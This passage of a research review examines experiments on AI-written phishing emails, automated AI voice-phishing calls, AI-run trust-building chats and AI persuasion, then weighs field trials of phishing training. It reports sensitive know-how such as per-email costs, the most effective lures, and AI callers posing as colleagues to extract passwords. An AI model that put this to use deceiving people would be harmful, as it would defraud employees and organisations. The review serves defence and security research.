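Other workplace studies have compared generic emails. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) reports a test on the roughly 9,000 employees of a large public university. In lateral phishing, an attacker sends emails from a colleague's hijacked account, so they seem to come from inside the organization. The AI's emails did about as well as those written by communications professionals when the supposed sender was a supervisor, and significantly better when the story was tied to current events. Student workers were the most likely to click and to enter their details.

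*The Impact of Emerging Phishing Threats* (Weinz, Zannone and colleagues, 2025) tested employees of three organizations. According to Czybik and colleagues, the study covered 36,699 people, and AI-written emails drew click rates above 30%, particularly in smaller companies, and sometimes did better than conventional phishing. In a small company, a few clicks can change the rate substantially.

The generic emails in Braunschweig fit this pattern, with overall click rates of 4.1% for the human-written emails and 3.7% for the AI-written ones. These larger studies support a more modest but more solid claim than the 54% experiment does: when everyone gets the same email, AI writes it about as well as a competent professional.

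### Which personal details persuade people

Testing very personal lures on real staff is awkward, because an email that names a real colleague and project involves that colleague in the deception. For *Engineered Persuasion* (2026), Francia, Hansen and colleagues instead surveyed 180 working adults in the United States, asking them to describe their job, a coworker and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing emails for each person, at four levels of detail. The first level used only the name of the workplace, the second added the person's name and job title, the third added their responsibilities, and the fourth added the coworker and the project.

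The participants knew that every email was fake. They rated how convincing each one was, from 0 to 100, and said whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it. Each extra level raised the rating by 2.4 points and the odds of choosing to click by 28%. Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubles the odds (1.28³ ≈ 2.1), which would raise a 20% chance of clicking to about 34%, but it adds only about 7 points to the rating.

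Participants also became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when the request came through a channel their workplace would not use. In this study the participants had supplied the facts themselves, but an AI that guesses someone's job from old web pages will make some of these mistakes.

The most worrying result is that as the emails became more personal, fewer of the people who did not intend to click chose to report them, and more chose to delete them. If real employees behave the same way, personalization would weaken the defense that mattered most in the fifty-person calculation, a report that ends the campaign. But this is weak evidence about a real office, where employees aren't told that the next eight emails are phishing and where clicking has consequences.

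### Three cents an email

Czybik and colleagues produced 4,010 personalized emails for about $120, or 3 cents each, including web searches and the estimated rent of a graphics processor. Each email took 45 seconds. Heiding and colleagues put their cost at about 4 cents per email in model fees, plus a cent for internet domains. Writing an email by hand took 7 minutes in Czybik's study and 34 minutes in Heiding's, though Heiding's team timed only four cases.

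For Tarn's 400 employees, this means between $12 and $20 with AI, or between 47 and 227 hours of a person's time without it. The human-written emails had a higher click rate, but each click still cost far more. At $34.55 an hour, the average US wage that Heiding and colleagues use, an email that takes seven minutes to write costs about $4, so each click in Braunschweig cost around $17, compared with about 29 cents for each click on the AI's emails.

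The effect on a criminal's profits is much less certain. Heiding and colleagues estimate that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable in large campaigns. Their estimate depends on the share of clicks that earn the attacker money, but they found no credible figure for it. They instead used one from marketing, where a median of 2.35% of clicks lead to a sale, and assumed a payoff of $136 each time. Under these assumptions, an attacker on low wages who spent $16,120 to build the tool would break even at 9,878 targets.

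That calculation uses the 54% click rate, which came from volunteers who had signed up for emails. With the 10% rate from Braunschweig, the same formula gives a break-even point of roughly 70,000 targets. An attacker could still send that many emails, but filters and security teams would have far more chances to notice them.

A legitimate red team also has to review its emails before sending them, a step that a criminal can skip. Czybik and colleagues read every email and removed four as inappropriate. In the earlier study, checking an AI-written email took about a minute even when it needed no changes. At the same wage, that minute costs 58 cents, nearly 20 times as much as generating the email. Reviewing emails for all 400 people at Tarn would take almost seven hours. That is much less work than writing them by hand, but the 3-cent figure leaves out this review and so applies only to an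 attacker.

### A vendor's scoreboard

Hoxhunt, a company that sells phishing training, has run its own contest between AI and human red teams. Hoxhunt's *AI-Powered Phishing Outperforms Elite Red Teams in 2025* (2025) gives these click rates:

| | 2023 | November 2024 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.9% | 2.1% | 2.78% |
| Human red teams | 4.2% | 2.3% | 2.25% |
| AI compared with humans | 31% lower | 10% lower | 24% higher |

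The company describes the change from 31% below the human click rate to 24% above it as a 55% improvement by the AI. But the AI's click rate was slightly lower at the end than at the start. It overtook the human rate because the human rate fell by almost half. If the human emails had still had a 4.2% click rate in March 2025, the AI's rate would have been 34% lower, a slightly wider gap than in 2023.

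Hoxhunt concedes that the 2023 figures are not a fair reference point. That year, the AI was ChatGPT 3.5 with a single prompt, while the later rounds used an agent with access to each user's role and country. The last two rounds are easier to compare. Between them, the AI's rate rose from 2.1% to 2.78%, while the human rate barely changed. Each round included 70,000 AI-made simulations, so the rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

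The AI's lead could have other explanations. The company does not report assigning the emails at random, so the AI's recipients may have differed from the humans'. The agent's job also included improving attacks that people had written, so some of its successes were partly due to those people. The final lead is also small, at half a percentage point. Among Tarn's 400 employees, 11 people would fall for the AI's emails and 9 for the human red team's.

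In July 2026, Hoxhunt claimed on its product page *Fight AI with AI* that its agents had beaten elite red teams in that year's testing. The page gave no click rates. The claim is plausible given how much models have improved, but it comes from an advertisement for the agent and adds very little evidence.

Between two academic experiments, the gap between AI and human emails also closed mainly because the click rate for human-written emails fell. For Heiding's earlier study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Czybik and colleagues give click rates of up to 44% for emails by GPT-4 and up to 79% for emails that people wrote using psychological techniques. In the later experiment, both rates were 54%, a rise of 10 points for AI and a fall of 25 for humans. The human-written emails differed between rounds, so these comparisons cannot show how fast AI is improving. A vendor with millions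 of users could easily fix this by sending the same set of old human-written emails in every round.

### What a click shows about an organization

Czybik and colleagues put their server on the university's list of approved senders so that the filter would not block emails meant to test the staff. This was probably unnecessary, because the university's commercial security systems flagged only 1 of 3,949 emails.

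AI might make a better filter. Heiding and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge 381 emails, and it flagged 97% of the 363 phishing emails and none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen legitimate emails are far too few to show that a filter is safe to use. A filter that wrongly flagged 15% of legitimate mail, which Tarn would switch off within a day, would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 18 right.

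The story a phishing email tells can affect its click rate as much as whether a human or an AI wrote it. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarizes a 2017 experiment by Goel, Williams and Dincelli, who sent eight kinds of phishing email to 7,225 undergraduates. A threat to the students' course registration drew a 37.3% click rate, against an average of 13.3%. This 2.8-fold difference came from changing the story, without a language model, and is larger than the effect of AI personalization in Braunschweig. *Different Seas Different Phishes* (2025), an analysis of more than 68,000 simulated phishing emails at 36 organizations, also reports substantial differences between stories and between industries. A red team that wants an alarming click rate can therefore get one by choosing the right story, and a company that wants a low one can send phishing emails that are easier to spot.

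Tarn would need to know why people clicked before it could fix anything. The Braunschweig team recorded clicks anonymously, as the staff council required, and only 19 people completed the follow-up survey. Bethany and colleagues learned more by questioning 34 employees who had entered their login details. The main reasons were the sender's identity, the apparent relevance of the email and a sense of urgency. An answer like "it came from my supervisor" is much more useful to a company than a figure such as 10%, because the company can act on it, for example by telling staff that no supervisor will ever send them a login link.

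Clicking a phishing link is also only an early step toward actual damage. In the two personalization experiments, the links led only to a survey or a training page, and nobody had to give up a password. By contrast, Bethany and colleagues describe a real attack on their university that affected seven accounts and aimed to divert payments overseas. Dealing with it took more than 2,000 hours of work and cost an estimated $73,500.

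The most expensive phishing email for Tarn might be a false notice of new bank details. It needs no link, so its click rate would be zero even if it worked. Whether a clerk clicks on links may not predict whether they would phone the supplier before changing the account number. To find out, Tarn would have to send a false request and see whether the clerk changes the number, which none of these experiments did.

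## Experiments with AI voices and long conversations

A password reset at Tarn usually starts with a phone call, and a change of bank details might follow a week of friendly messages from someone the clerk takes for a supplier. The email results don't establish how well an AI would do in either case, because a phishing email needs only one click and the sender never has to answer a question. Several groups have tested AI in conversation since 2024, nearly always on volunteers rather than on people at work.

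### 240 stand-in secretaries

*On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks* (Figueiredo, Carvalho and colleagues, 2024) introduced ViKing, a system that makes phone calls without a human operator. Software turns the other person's speech into text, a language model (GPT-4 Turbo, now long outdated) writes a reply, and a synthetic voice reads it out.

The team recruited 240 people through Prolific, a website for paid research volunteers, and asked each to play a secretary at a fictitious company. Each participant saw a web page with some public facts about the company and some protected ones. ViKing then called each person three times, and the order of the calls was random. Two calls were harmless, such as one from a courier who needed the address. In the third, the bot posed as someone with a reason to want the chief executive's direct number or the secretary's password or social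 security number. The participants didn't know that the callers were automated or that one of them was hostile.

The researchers ran the experiment four times, with 60 new people and a stronger warning each time. The shares below are calculated from their breakdown of the failed calls, and the last column uses the same Wilson formula as before.

| What the participants heard beforehand | Gave up protected information | Share | 95% interval |
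|---|---|---|---|
| Be professional | 46 of 60 | 77% | 65% to 86% |
| Also, secretaries should not give sensitive information to unknown callers | 35 of 60 | 58% | 46% to 70% |
| Also, examples of such information, including passwords and direct numbers | 23 of 60 | 38% | 27% to 51% |
| Also, phone fraudsters have already attacked this company | 20 of 60 | 33% | 23% to 46% |

The warnings clearly helped, although the last drop, from 23 people to 20, could easily be chance. It's more troubling that 38% of the third group gave the bot something on their list of things not to give out. A hostile call cost about 39 cents. If each of three employees has an independent one-in-three chance of giving in, an attacker who calls all three has a 70% chance of succeeding with at least one, for about $1.20.

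Of the 116 people who withheld the information, 48 said they weren't authorized and offered to transfer the call or asked for an email, rather than flatly refusing. The bot then hung up. Tarn could require employees to send every such request through another channel, so that they wouldn't need to work out whether the caller is lying.

Figueiredo and colleagues also found that longer calls succeeded less often, and suggest that a long conversation gives people more chances to notice something wrong. But the bot ended a call once it succeeded, so successful calls would have been shorter anyway.

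### How far role-play can stand for a workplace

The participants playing the secretary risked nothing, because the password was fictional and nobody could get fired. Many people in the first group also probably took "professional" to mean "helpful". One participant, who worked for an IT company, commented that their company never gives out the chief executive's direct number, but they had just given one to the bot. If role-play can override a habit from someone's job, the 77% is probably higher than it would be in a real office.

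Other features of the experiment would tend to make the volunteers harder to fool than real employees. They had opted in to studies that involve deception, and they had nothing to do except take three calls, while a real secretary may be answering the phone in the middle of something else. On the other hand, a real secretary knows what the head of IT sounds like and can ask a colleague. The net effect of these differences is hard to judge, so the downward trend is more reliable than any single percentage in the table. The experiment also didn't compare ViKing with a human caller, so it can't show whether a practiced con artist would have done better.

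Later studies of voice phishing are larger but less realistic. Heiding, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Models' Capability to Automate Voice Phishing Attacks*, gave 4,100 US adults a recording or transcript of a scam call and asked how they would respond. Overall, 16.5% said they would or might comply, but the figure was 36% for a call about a relative in distress. The best predictor of compliance was how persuasive the caller seemed. *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques* (2026) reports that voice phishing succeeded 6.6% of the time, compared with 48.3% for phishing emails. Distrust was the most common reason for saying no to a call.

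The three figures for voice (52% across all of ViKing's groups, 16.5% and 6.6%) measure different things. ViKing's participants had to deal with a live caller who kept talking, while people in the survey by Heiding and colleagues only had to say what they would do, and a recording is easy to refuse. None of these figures is a decent estimate for Tarn's help desk.

### Whether people can hear that a voice is synthetic

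Staff might protect themselves by listening for a fake voice. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether 22 listeners could identify AI voices in 16 short clips from the start of scam calls. Human speakers recorded eight of the clips and a commercial voice generator produced the other eight, both using the same four scripts in calm and urgent versions. The listeners classified 37.5% of the clips correctly. Most of them took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI.

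Bhatti and colleagues conclude that people can't reliably tell synthetic voices from human ones. But random guessing would give 50%, and people who do much worse than that have probably heard a difference but mistaken which voice was human. The set included only two synthetic voices and two human speakers, and the humans were reading scripted "uh"s and "um"s, which may have made them sound artificial. The 37.5% probably reflects those four voices more than synthetic speech in general.

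*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), a much larger study, had less dramatic results. It collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game with voices from 138 systems. The players correctly identified 71.2% of the fake clips, about the same as in a 2021 version of the game, but only 64.1% of the real ones, down from 72.7%. They identified 61.3% of the fakes from commercial services, the kind an attacker can most easily buy.

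These rates would be close to useless on a help desk, because nearly all of its callers are genuine. Suppose Tarn's gets 1,000 calls, and 10 of them use a commercial synthetic voice. Staff who judged as well as the players would flag 6 of the fakes and about 355 real people, so fewer than 2% of the calls they flagged would be fake. Müller and Choong's detection software was right 94.5% of the time. If it were equally accurate on real and fake voices, it would flag 64 calls, including 9 of the fakes. But Müller and Choong caution that such detectors often fail on unfamiliar voice systems.

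Fake voices may be even harder to detect in real calls than in the game, where people knew that about half the clips were fake and learned the answer after every round. *I Hear, Therefore I Trust* (2026) argues that tests like this, which take voices out of their everyday setting, overestimate how well people detect fakes.

Noticing that a caller is an AI may not help much. When Figueiredo and colleagues told ViKing's participants that they had spoken to an AI, 82% said they had recognized it at once or after a few exchanges. Some of that is surely hindsight, but 52% had given up protected information, so at least a third of all participants must have both given up information and said they had recognized the AI. Tarn would do better to call back on the number in the staff directory, which also works against a human impostor.

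### A week of messages

In a romance-baiting scam, criminals befriend a stranger online, build trust over weeks of messages, and then steer the victim into a fake investment. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with human operators at the trust-building stage.

The 22 participants, mostly from a university community, believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online. For seven days, each participant chatted by text with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. One partner was a person and the other was an AI agent. Both followed an agenda based on real scammers' playbooks, with the romance removed. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

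Participants rated the AI higher on trust (p = 0.007), and 46% installed the app it recommended, compared with 18% for the human partner. With 22 participants, those percentages correspond to 10 and 4 installations. The evidence is stronger for the difference in trust than for the difference in installations. Every participant met both partners, so the significance of the installation result depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four people who installed the human's app also installed the AI's, an exact test gives p = 0.03. If only three did, it gives 0.07, and if none did, 0.18.

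The comparison also favored the AI in some ways. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who chatted as part of their normal duties, and Gressel and colleagues say real scammers would probably do better. The AI recommended a productivity app and the humans a puzzle game, and a puzzle game may appeal to fewer people. Another 10 people dropped out before the end of the week.

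Still, an AI kept up a false identity for a week, even after it forgot one participant's name and introduced itself a second time. Once the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. Some had been suspicious earlier, but nearly all of those had talked themselves out of it. A clerk at Tarn might also talk themselves out of suspecting a pleasant new contact at a supplier. But the clerk wouldn't be told to chat for 15 minutes a day, and changing a bank account is a much bigger favor than trying an app.

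### Persuading people who are free to agree

The largest of these experiments tested persuasion without a scam. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. The shifts below are relative to those of people who chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

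| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| The best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours, and could win up to £1,000. After losing to the AI, some of them had eight hours of coaching against it and debated it again, but still trailed by about 4 points.

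The fourth study measured behavior. Participants talked to an AI or to a canvasser from a fundraising firm, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

This is strong evidence about persuasion, but it transfers poorly to a help desk. The participants were free to agree, and no rule required them to check anything before giving up their pound. Tarn's clerk has a rule about phoning the supplier, and however many good reasons an AI gave for the new bank account, they would not change who answers the phone at the old number. The participants also risked only a pound, while an employee who breaks a payment rule may lose a job.

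A change of opinion is also a poor predictor of what someone will do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed real petitions by more than 10 percentage points, but that the effects on attitudes and on behavior were uncorrelated.

The AI's lead over the debaters seems to have come from how much it wrote. It wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. Reading 294 words aloud takes about two minutes, and few help-desk workers would listen that long, so much of the advantage might disappear in a phone call. It could remain in email or support chat.

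Two of the findings do apply to workplaces, and both are worrying. Participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and both were about equally persuasive, so an employee who judges a request by how plausible it sounds has little protection. The effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the team asked again months later, but a fraudster only needs an employee to stay convinced until the payment goes through.

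Persuasion matters most where a procedure leaves room for judgment. For example, someone who can lift a three-day hold on an urgent payment has to decide whether the requester's story is good enough. That decision is much closer to what Hackenburg and colleagues tested.

### The missing test on a real help desk

No published trial appears to have had an AI caller test a real help desk with the organization's consent. Figueiredo and colleagues suggested a pilot inside a company's security training as future work.

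Such calls can be arranged. In *Towards a Security Lifecycle Model against Social Engineering Attacks* (2015), a human tester phoned employees of real organizations, tried to get their passwords, and told each organization's IT manager what share of employees had given one up. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, researchers ran their own telephone phishing scam to compare different versions of it. Kosinski reports in *Scam (increasingly) likely* that human testers at IBM say they have succeeded every time they asked a client's help desk for a password reset. Criminals have used the same approach on large companies.

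The closest thing to a live test of an AI caller is a contest held in August 2024 at DEF CON, a hacker convention. Carpenter (2024), who built the AI callers and works for the training company KnowBe4, describes it in *[PROVED] Unsuspecting Call Recipients Are Super Vulnerable to AI Vishing*. The AI and a human team each had 22 minutes to call people who weren't expecting it and collect pieces of information. The AI collected 17 and the humans 12, but the humans won by 1,500 points to 1,450 because they went for more valuable ones. The contest shows that an AI could compete with humans on live calls in 2024, but it gives no failure rate, and a single round between two teams can't establish which is better.

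TechTarget's *Real world AI voice cloning attack* is a red-teamer's account of one attack with a cloned voice, not a trial. Companies such as Brightside already sell simulated AI calls to test staff, so they may well have the data that researchers lack. A useful trial would assign AI and human callers at random to the same help desk, count how many false reset requests the staff approved, and record whether they followed the identity check each time. If they followed it and still approved a false request, the help desk needs a better check, and more training in spotting fake voices would not fix the problem.

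## Field trials of whether phishing simulations make staff safer

When employees fail a security test, most companies respond with more training. Phishing simulation is the only kind of test for which researchers have properly checked whether this works. Their trials covered thousands of employees, and the better ones compared trained employees with a randomly chosen group who got no training. The trials count clicks on emails, not false approvals at a help desk, but they are the best evidence on whether finding a human weakness leads to fixing it.

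### Eight months at a hospital system

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed trial, which UC San Diego Health, a large hospital system, ran in 2023. The hospital system sent 19,789 employees one simulated phishing email a month for eight months, using ten lures. It randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950. Employees in the control group who clicked saw an error page. Those who clicked in the other four groups saw embedded training, which was either a page of advice or an interactive exercise. Each came in a general version and a version tailored to the email the employee had fallen for.

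Averaged over the ten lures, the control group clicked on 13.8% of the emails and the training groups on 12.0%, a gap of 1.7 percentage points before rounding. After adjusting for differences between lures and months, Ho and colleagues estimated that training reduced the odds of clicking by 9.5%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 14%, so it very likely had some effect. In a mailing to 400 people at Tarn, it would prevent about 7 clicks, which would make little difference to an attacker who needs only one click.

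The lure mattered far more. These are six of the ten, with the four training groups averaged together:

| Lure | Control group clicked | Training groups clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Outlook password reset | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Shared document | 9.6% | 6.8% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Change to the dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
| Change to the vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |

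The effect is small partly because embedded training reaches only the people who click, typically about a tenth of the staff in any month. Many of the others click later. By the end of the trial, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails and fell for the eighth.

The employees who reached a lesson mostly ignored it. Depending on the group, between 37% and 51% of training sessions lasted zero seconds. Over half ended within 10 seconds, and employees completed only 24%. The 1.7-point difference therefore comes from a program in which most lessons went unread, and employees who read them attentively might learn more.

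The hospital also required everyone to take an annual security course, which employees could not simply close. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people who had taken it recently clicked less than those who had taken it many months before. This is weaker evidence, because nearly everyone had taken the course at some point, so the comparison would miss a benefit that never faded.

### The people who finished the lesson

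One result looks much better for training. Employees who had completed at least one interactive lesson had 19% lower odds of clicking on a later email than employees who had been offered one but never finished it. That difference would lower a 12% chance of clicking to about 10%.

But the hospital did not choose at random who would finish the lessons. Employees who answer every question about phishing may also read their emails more carefully, and would have clicked less anyway. In that case, the 19% would reflect differences between employees rather than an effect of the lessons.

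Ho and colleagues offer a reason to doubt this explanation. If careful people are more likely to finish lessons, those who finished the plain page of advice should also have clicked on fewer phishing simulations later, and they didn't. That's a fair point, but finishing the plain page only required reaching a button at the bottom, while finishing the interactive lesson required answering all its questions. The people who finished the harder task could easily have been more careful to begin with.

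Random assignment allows a cleaner comparison between everyone offered an interactive lesson and everyone offered a plain page, whether or not they finished. Averaged over the ten lures, the two groups' click rates were 12.0% and 12.1%. But so few people finished the interactive lessons that even a real 19% benefit from finishing would barely show up in those averages. Ho and colleagues do not establish whether finishing helps. To find out, a company would have to get a random group of employees to finish, including those who would normally quit early.

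Selection can also make training look harmful. Each additional plain training page an employee completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of clicking on a phishing email later. Only employees who repeatedly fall for phishing emails can complete several of these pages, so the association may just reflect who was already most likely to click.

### A company where training did harm

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports a randomized trial in which training made employees more likely to fall for phishing. Over 15 months, a large company with businesses in logistics, finance and transport sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees. Only half of them, chosen at random, were shown a training page if they fell for one.

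The half with the training page clicked on about 6.1% of the emails (3,593 clicks), compared with about 5.2% (3,087) for the other half. They also took dangerous actions, such as entering a password on the fake site, more often (2,730 times against 2,155). The difference in click rates, about 0.9 percentage points, is small, but it is in the wrong direction and too large to put down to chance.

Lain and colleagues suggest that the page gave people a false sense of security. Of the survey respondents who remembered seeing it, 43% said it made them feel safe, and 40% agreed that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Only 151 of the 1,000 employees contacted completed the survey, so this is weak evidence. However, some employees interviewed for a later study by the same research group had taken a training page as a sign that the IT department had stopped a real attack.

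The same trial also tested warning banners, which reduced clicks far more than any lesson in these trials. The company put a banner at the top of some of the simulated emails, again chosen at random. Employees clicked on about 10.1% of emails without a banner, 3.6% of those with a one-sentence banner and 3.3% of those with a longer one that listed reasons for suspicion.

The trial may overstate how well the banner works. The company did not put these banners on genuine emails that looked suspicious, so employees may have learned that a banner meant a test. In real use, software also has to flag an email as suspicious before it can add a warning. The commercial filters in Braunschweig missed nearly all of the simulated phishing emails, so banners that depended on those filters would rarely have appeared.

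### A reminder may do as much as a lesson

In their next trial, reported in *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tried to separate the effect of embedded training's content from the effect of being caught. They sent three simulated emails to 4,554 employees of a Swiss company over six weeks. Some of those who entered login details saw a training page. Others instead received an email the next morning, copied to their manager, warning that a second failure would mean compulsory training. Some got both, and the control group never learned that they had failed.

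The table covers people who fell for at least one of the emails and still had another to come:

| Response to a failure | People | Clicked on all three emails | Entered details twice | Entered details all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 127 | 15.0% | 23.6% | 7.9% |
| Training page | 151 | 12.6% | 21.2% | 0.7% |
| Warning email | 136 | 6.6% | 14.0% | 1.5% |
| Both | 143 | 5.6% | 13.3% | 0.7% |

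The warning email prevented repeat failures about as well as the training page did, and prevented repeat clicks better. Adding the page to the email made very little difference. Lain and colleagues conclude that embedded training works by reminding people about phishing, and that its content hardly matters.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The email carried a threat and went to the employee's boss, so it may have worked through fear as much as through memory. The numbers are also small, with 7.9% of 127 being only ten people and 0.7% of 151 only one. Six weeks is too short to show whether either effect lasts.

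The trial also tested offering a box of chocolates to anyone who correctly reported a phishing email, and found no benefit. Sending the lesson the next day, when the employee might be less rushed, worked about as well as showing it immediately.

### Training everyone in advance

In Rozema and Davis's study of a financial technology firm, training came before the phishing test, so it wasn't limited to employees who clicked. Nearly all employees took a course of videos and a quiz, and half of those also did interactive exercises. In the test, 10.5% of the trained employees clicked, compared with 9.8% of the untrained.

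The paper's title states that training "(still) does not work", which is a stronger claim than this result supports. The firm had to train almost everyone to meet its regulatory obligations, so only 462 of the 12,511 participants were untrained. The 0.7-point gap has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. Training could have raised the click rate by up to 3.5 points or lowered it by up to 2, so a large benefit is unlikely, but a small one like the hospital's is still possible.

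Hard emails were a possible exception, as graded on the NIST Phish Scale, which combines giveaway cues with how well the story fits the recipient's job. Training's effect was 9 to 10 points better on hard emails than on easy ones. Rozema and Davis call the overall interaction between training and difficulty not significant, but its p-value was 0.014, below the usual threshold of 0.05. The result could still be due to chance, because only about 170 untrained people received a hard email if those emails were spread evenly. It deserves another trial with a bigger control group because competent attackers send hard emails.

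The scale may need revision, and Rozema and Davis question whether it will remain relevant to AI-written emails. A language model makes few spelling mistakes, so most of these emails would have few cues, and the grade would depend mainly on the story.

### Why people who click once click again

Most companies have no control group, only a log of who clicked on which simulated phishing email. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* examines the problems with using such a log to judge training. The researchers used 192,840 records from 19,341 staff at a US university, who received up to 17 simulated phishing emails between 2016 and 2020. Everyone who clicked saw a lesson. Of the people who clicked on one email, 20.0% clicked on the next, compared with 9.3% of those who hadn't clicked on the first.

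A lesson with no effect could produce almost the same gap as the one at the university, so the gap doesn't show that the lesson doubled the risk. Suppose 100 of Tarn's employees click on 30% of phishing emails, the other 300 click on 5%, and the lesson changes nothing. On the first email, 30 people from the smaller group and 15 from the larger one click. Those 45 click on the second email at a rate of 22%, because most of them are people who click often. The other 355 click at a rate of 10%.

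In the same invented example, 78% of the 45 people who clicked and saw the lesson did not click the next time. A company that tracks only the people who clicked could report this as a success.

The researchers made two corrections to get closer to the true effect. First, they estimated how likely each person was to click, given their past clicks and reports, and gave more weight to surprising cases, such as a click by someone who rarely clicks. In the reweighted records, the clickers and non-clickers have similar histories. Second, they adjusted for lasting differences between people, using each person's response to the first email, job, department and mix of tests to stand in for a general tendency to click.

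Their estimates of how much one click, together with its lesson, changes the chance of clicking on the next email vary enormously:

| Method | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Comparing each person with their own average | −8.8 points |
| No correction | +11.6 points |
| Correcting for past behavior | +9.8 points |
| Correcting for lasting differences | +1.4 points |
| Both corrections | +7.1 points |

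The negative number is an artifact. Someone who clicks on one email out of ten has a lower click rate on the other nine than on all ten, so each click seems to be followed by an improvement. A company that used this common method would credit its simulations with an improvement that hadn't happened.

The researchers think the true effect lies between 1.4 and 7.1 points. They also estimate that lasting differences between people may account for 85% to 90% of the repeat clicking that a simple analysis would attribute to the earlier click. That share depends on the 1.4-point figure. If the true effect is closer to 7.1 points, the corrections explain only about 39% of the uncorrected estimate, so it is safer to say that lasting differences account for much of the repeat clicking than for nearly all of it.

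If the higher share is right, a list of repeat clickers mostly identifies people whose jobs or habits make them easy to phish, and Tarn should protect them in ways that don't depend on more training. For example, it could give them hardware keys, small devices that won't log them in to a fake site.

The lesson pages that appealed to emotion and also urged people to report phishing almost eliminated the effect of the earlier click. But the university used the emotional pages only with emails that played on curiosity, and those emails led to less repeat clicking anyway. It also showed a lesson to everyone who clicked, so statistical analysis can't fully separate the effect of the lesson from that of the click.

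### Falls of 52% and 79%

Other studies report far larger improvements. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness*, followed more than 1,300 employees of 20 companies, all owned by one European group, through 2024. Employees who fell for a simulated email had to finish a short course before resuming normal work, whereas most people in the hospital trial closed the lesson. The failure rate was 8.5% in January, before the training began, and averaged 4.2% in the last three months. Tóth and colleagues report a 52% reduction within six to eight months.

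They had no untrained control group. Their 31 email templates had failure rates from 0% to 36%, and different groups of employees received different templates, so part of the fall could come from a change in the mix of templates. They report that people who failed and took the course were 70% less likely to fail again. This figure appears to be based on the share of people who failed once and never again. The Tarn example shows how high that share can be even when a lesson has no effect.

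Their best evidence is about new employees. During hiring periods, newcomers made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the failures, so they failed at roughly three times the rate of their colleagues. Those colleagues may have done better because of training, or because they already knew what a normal email from the personnel department looks like.

KnowBe4 (2026), which sells training, claims that the share of employees likely to fall for a phishing email drops by 79% after one year. Its data cover 42 million simulations and 14.8 million users. The reported share starts at 33.2%, drops to 20.1% after 90 days and reaches 4.2% after a year. That is a fall of 87%, not 79%, and the company does not explain the difference. The announcement mentions no control group.

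The 14.8 million users received 42 million simulations, fewer than three each on average, so most of them cannot have taken a test every month for a year. The organizations measured after twelve months may also differ from those measured at the start, since clients unhappy with their results can cancel.

In the hospital's control group, the click rate depended heavily on the email. Staff clicked on 31.0% of the emails about vacation policy and 1.6% of the fake password resets. A company that sent the vacation email in January and the password reset in December would record a 95% fall in its click rate without any training.

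Pistachio, a training company, explains in its *Phishing Behaviour Report 2026* (2026) that an apparent rise in clicks at six months came with more simulations and a higher share of hard ones. That explanation is sensible, but a fall in clicks then needs the same check for changes in the number and difficulty of simulations.

The vendors' regular, compulsory training may well do more than a page that people close at once. The randomized trials have not properly tested it, so they don't prove that it fails. But every large improvement reported above comes from a comparison without an untrained group, while the trials that had one found changes of a percentage point or two, some for the better and some for the worse. KnowBe4 could settle much of the dispute by delaying training for a few hundred randomly chosen clients and sending trained and untrained clients the same emails.

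### Counting the people who raise the alarm

Simulations are more useful for measuring how many people report an attack. In *Phish Out of Water*, a joint study by NIST and Walmart, Jacobs, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50,000 Walmart employees. The employees reported 16.81% of the simulated emails and clicked on 7.22%, more than two reports for every click. The study compared 26 cues that can give away a phishing email and did not test training. Preliminary survey results suggest that the type of cue made no difference to clicking, which casts some doubt on lessons that teach people to look for particular cues.

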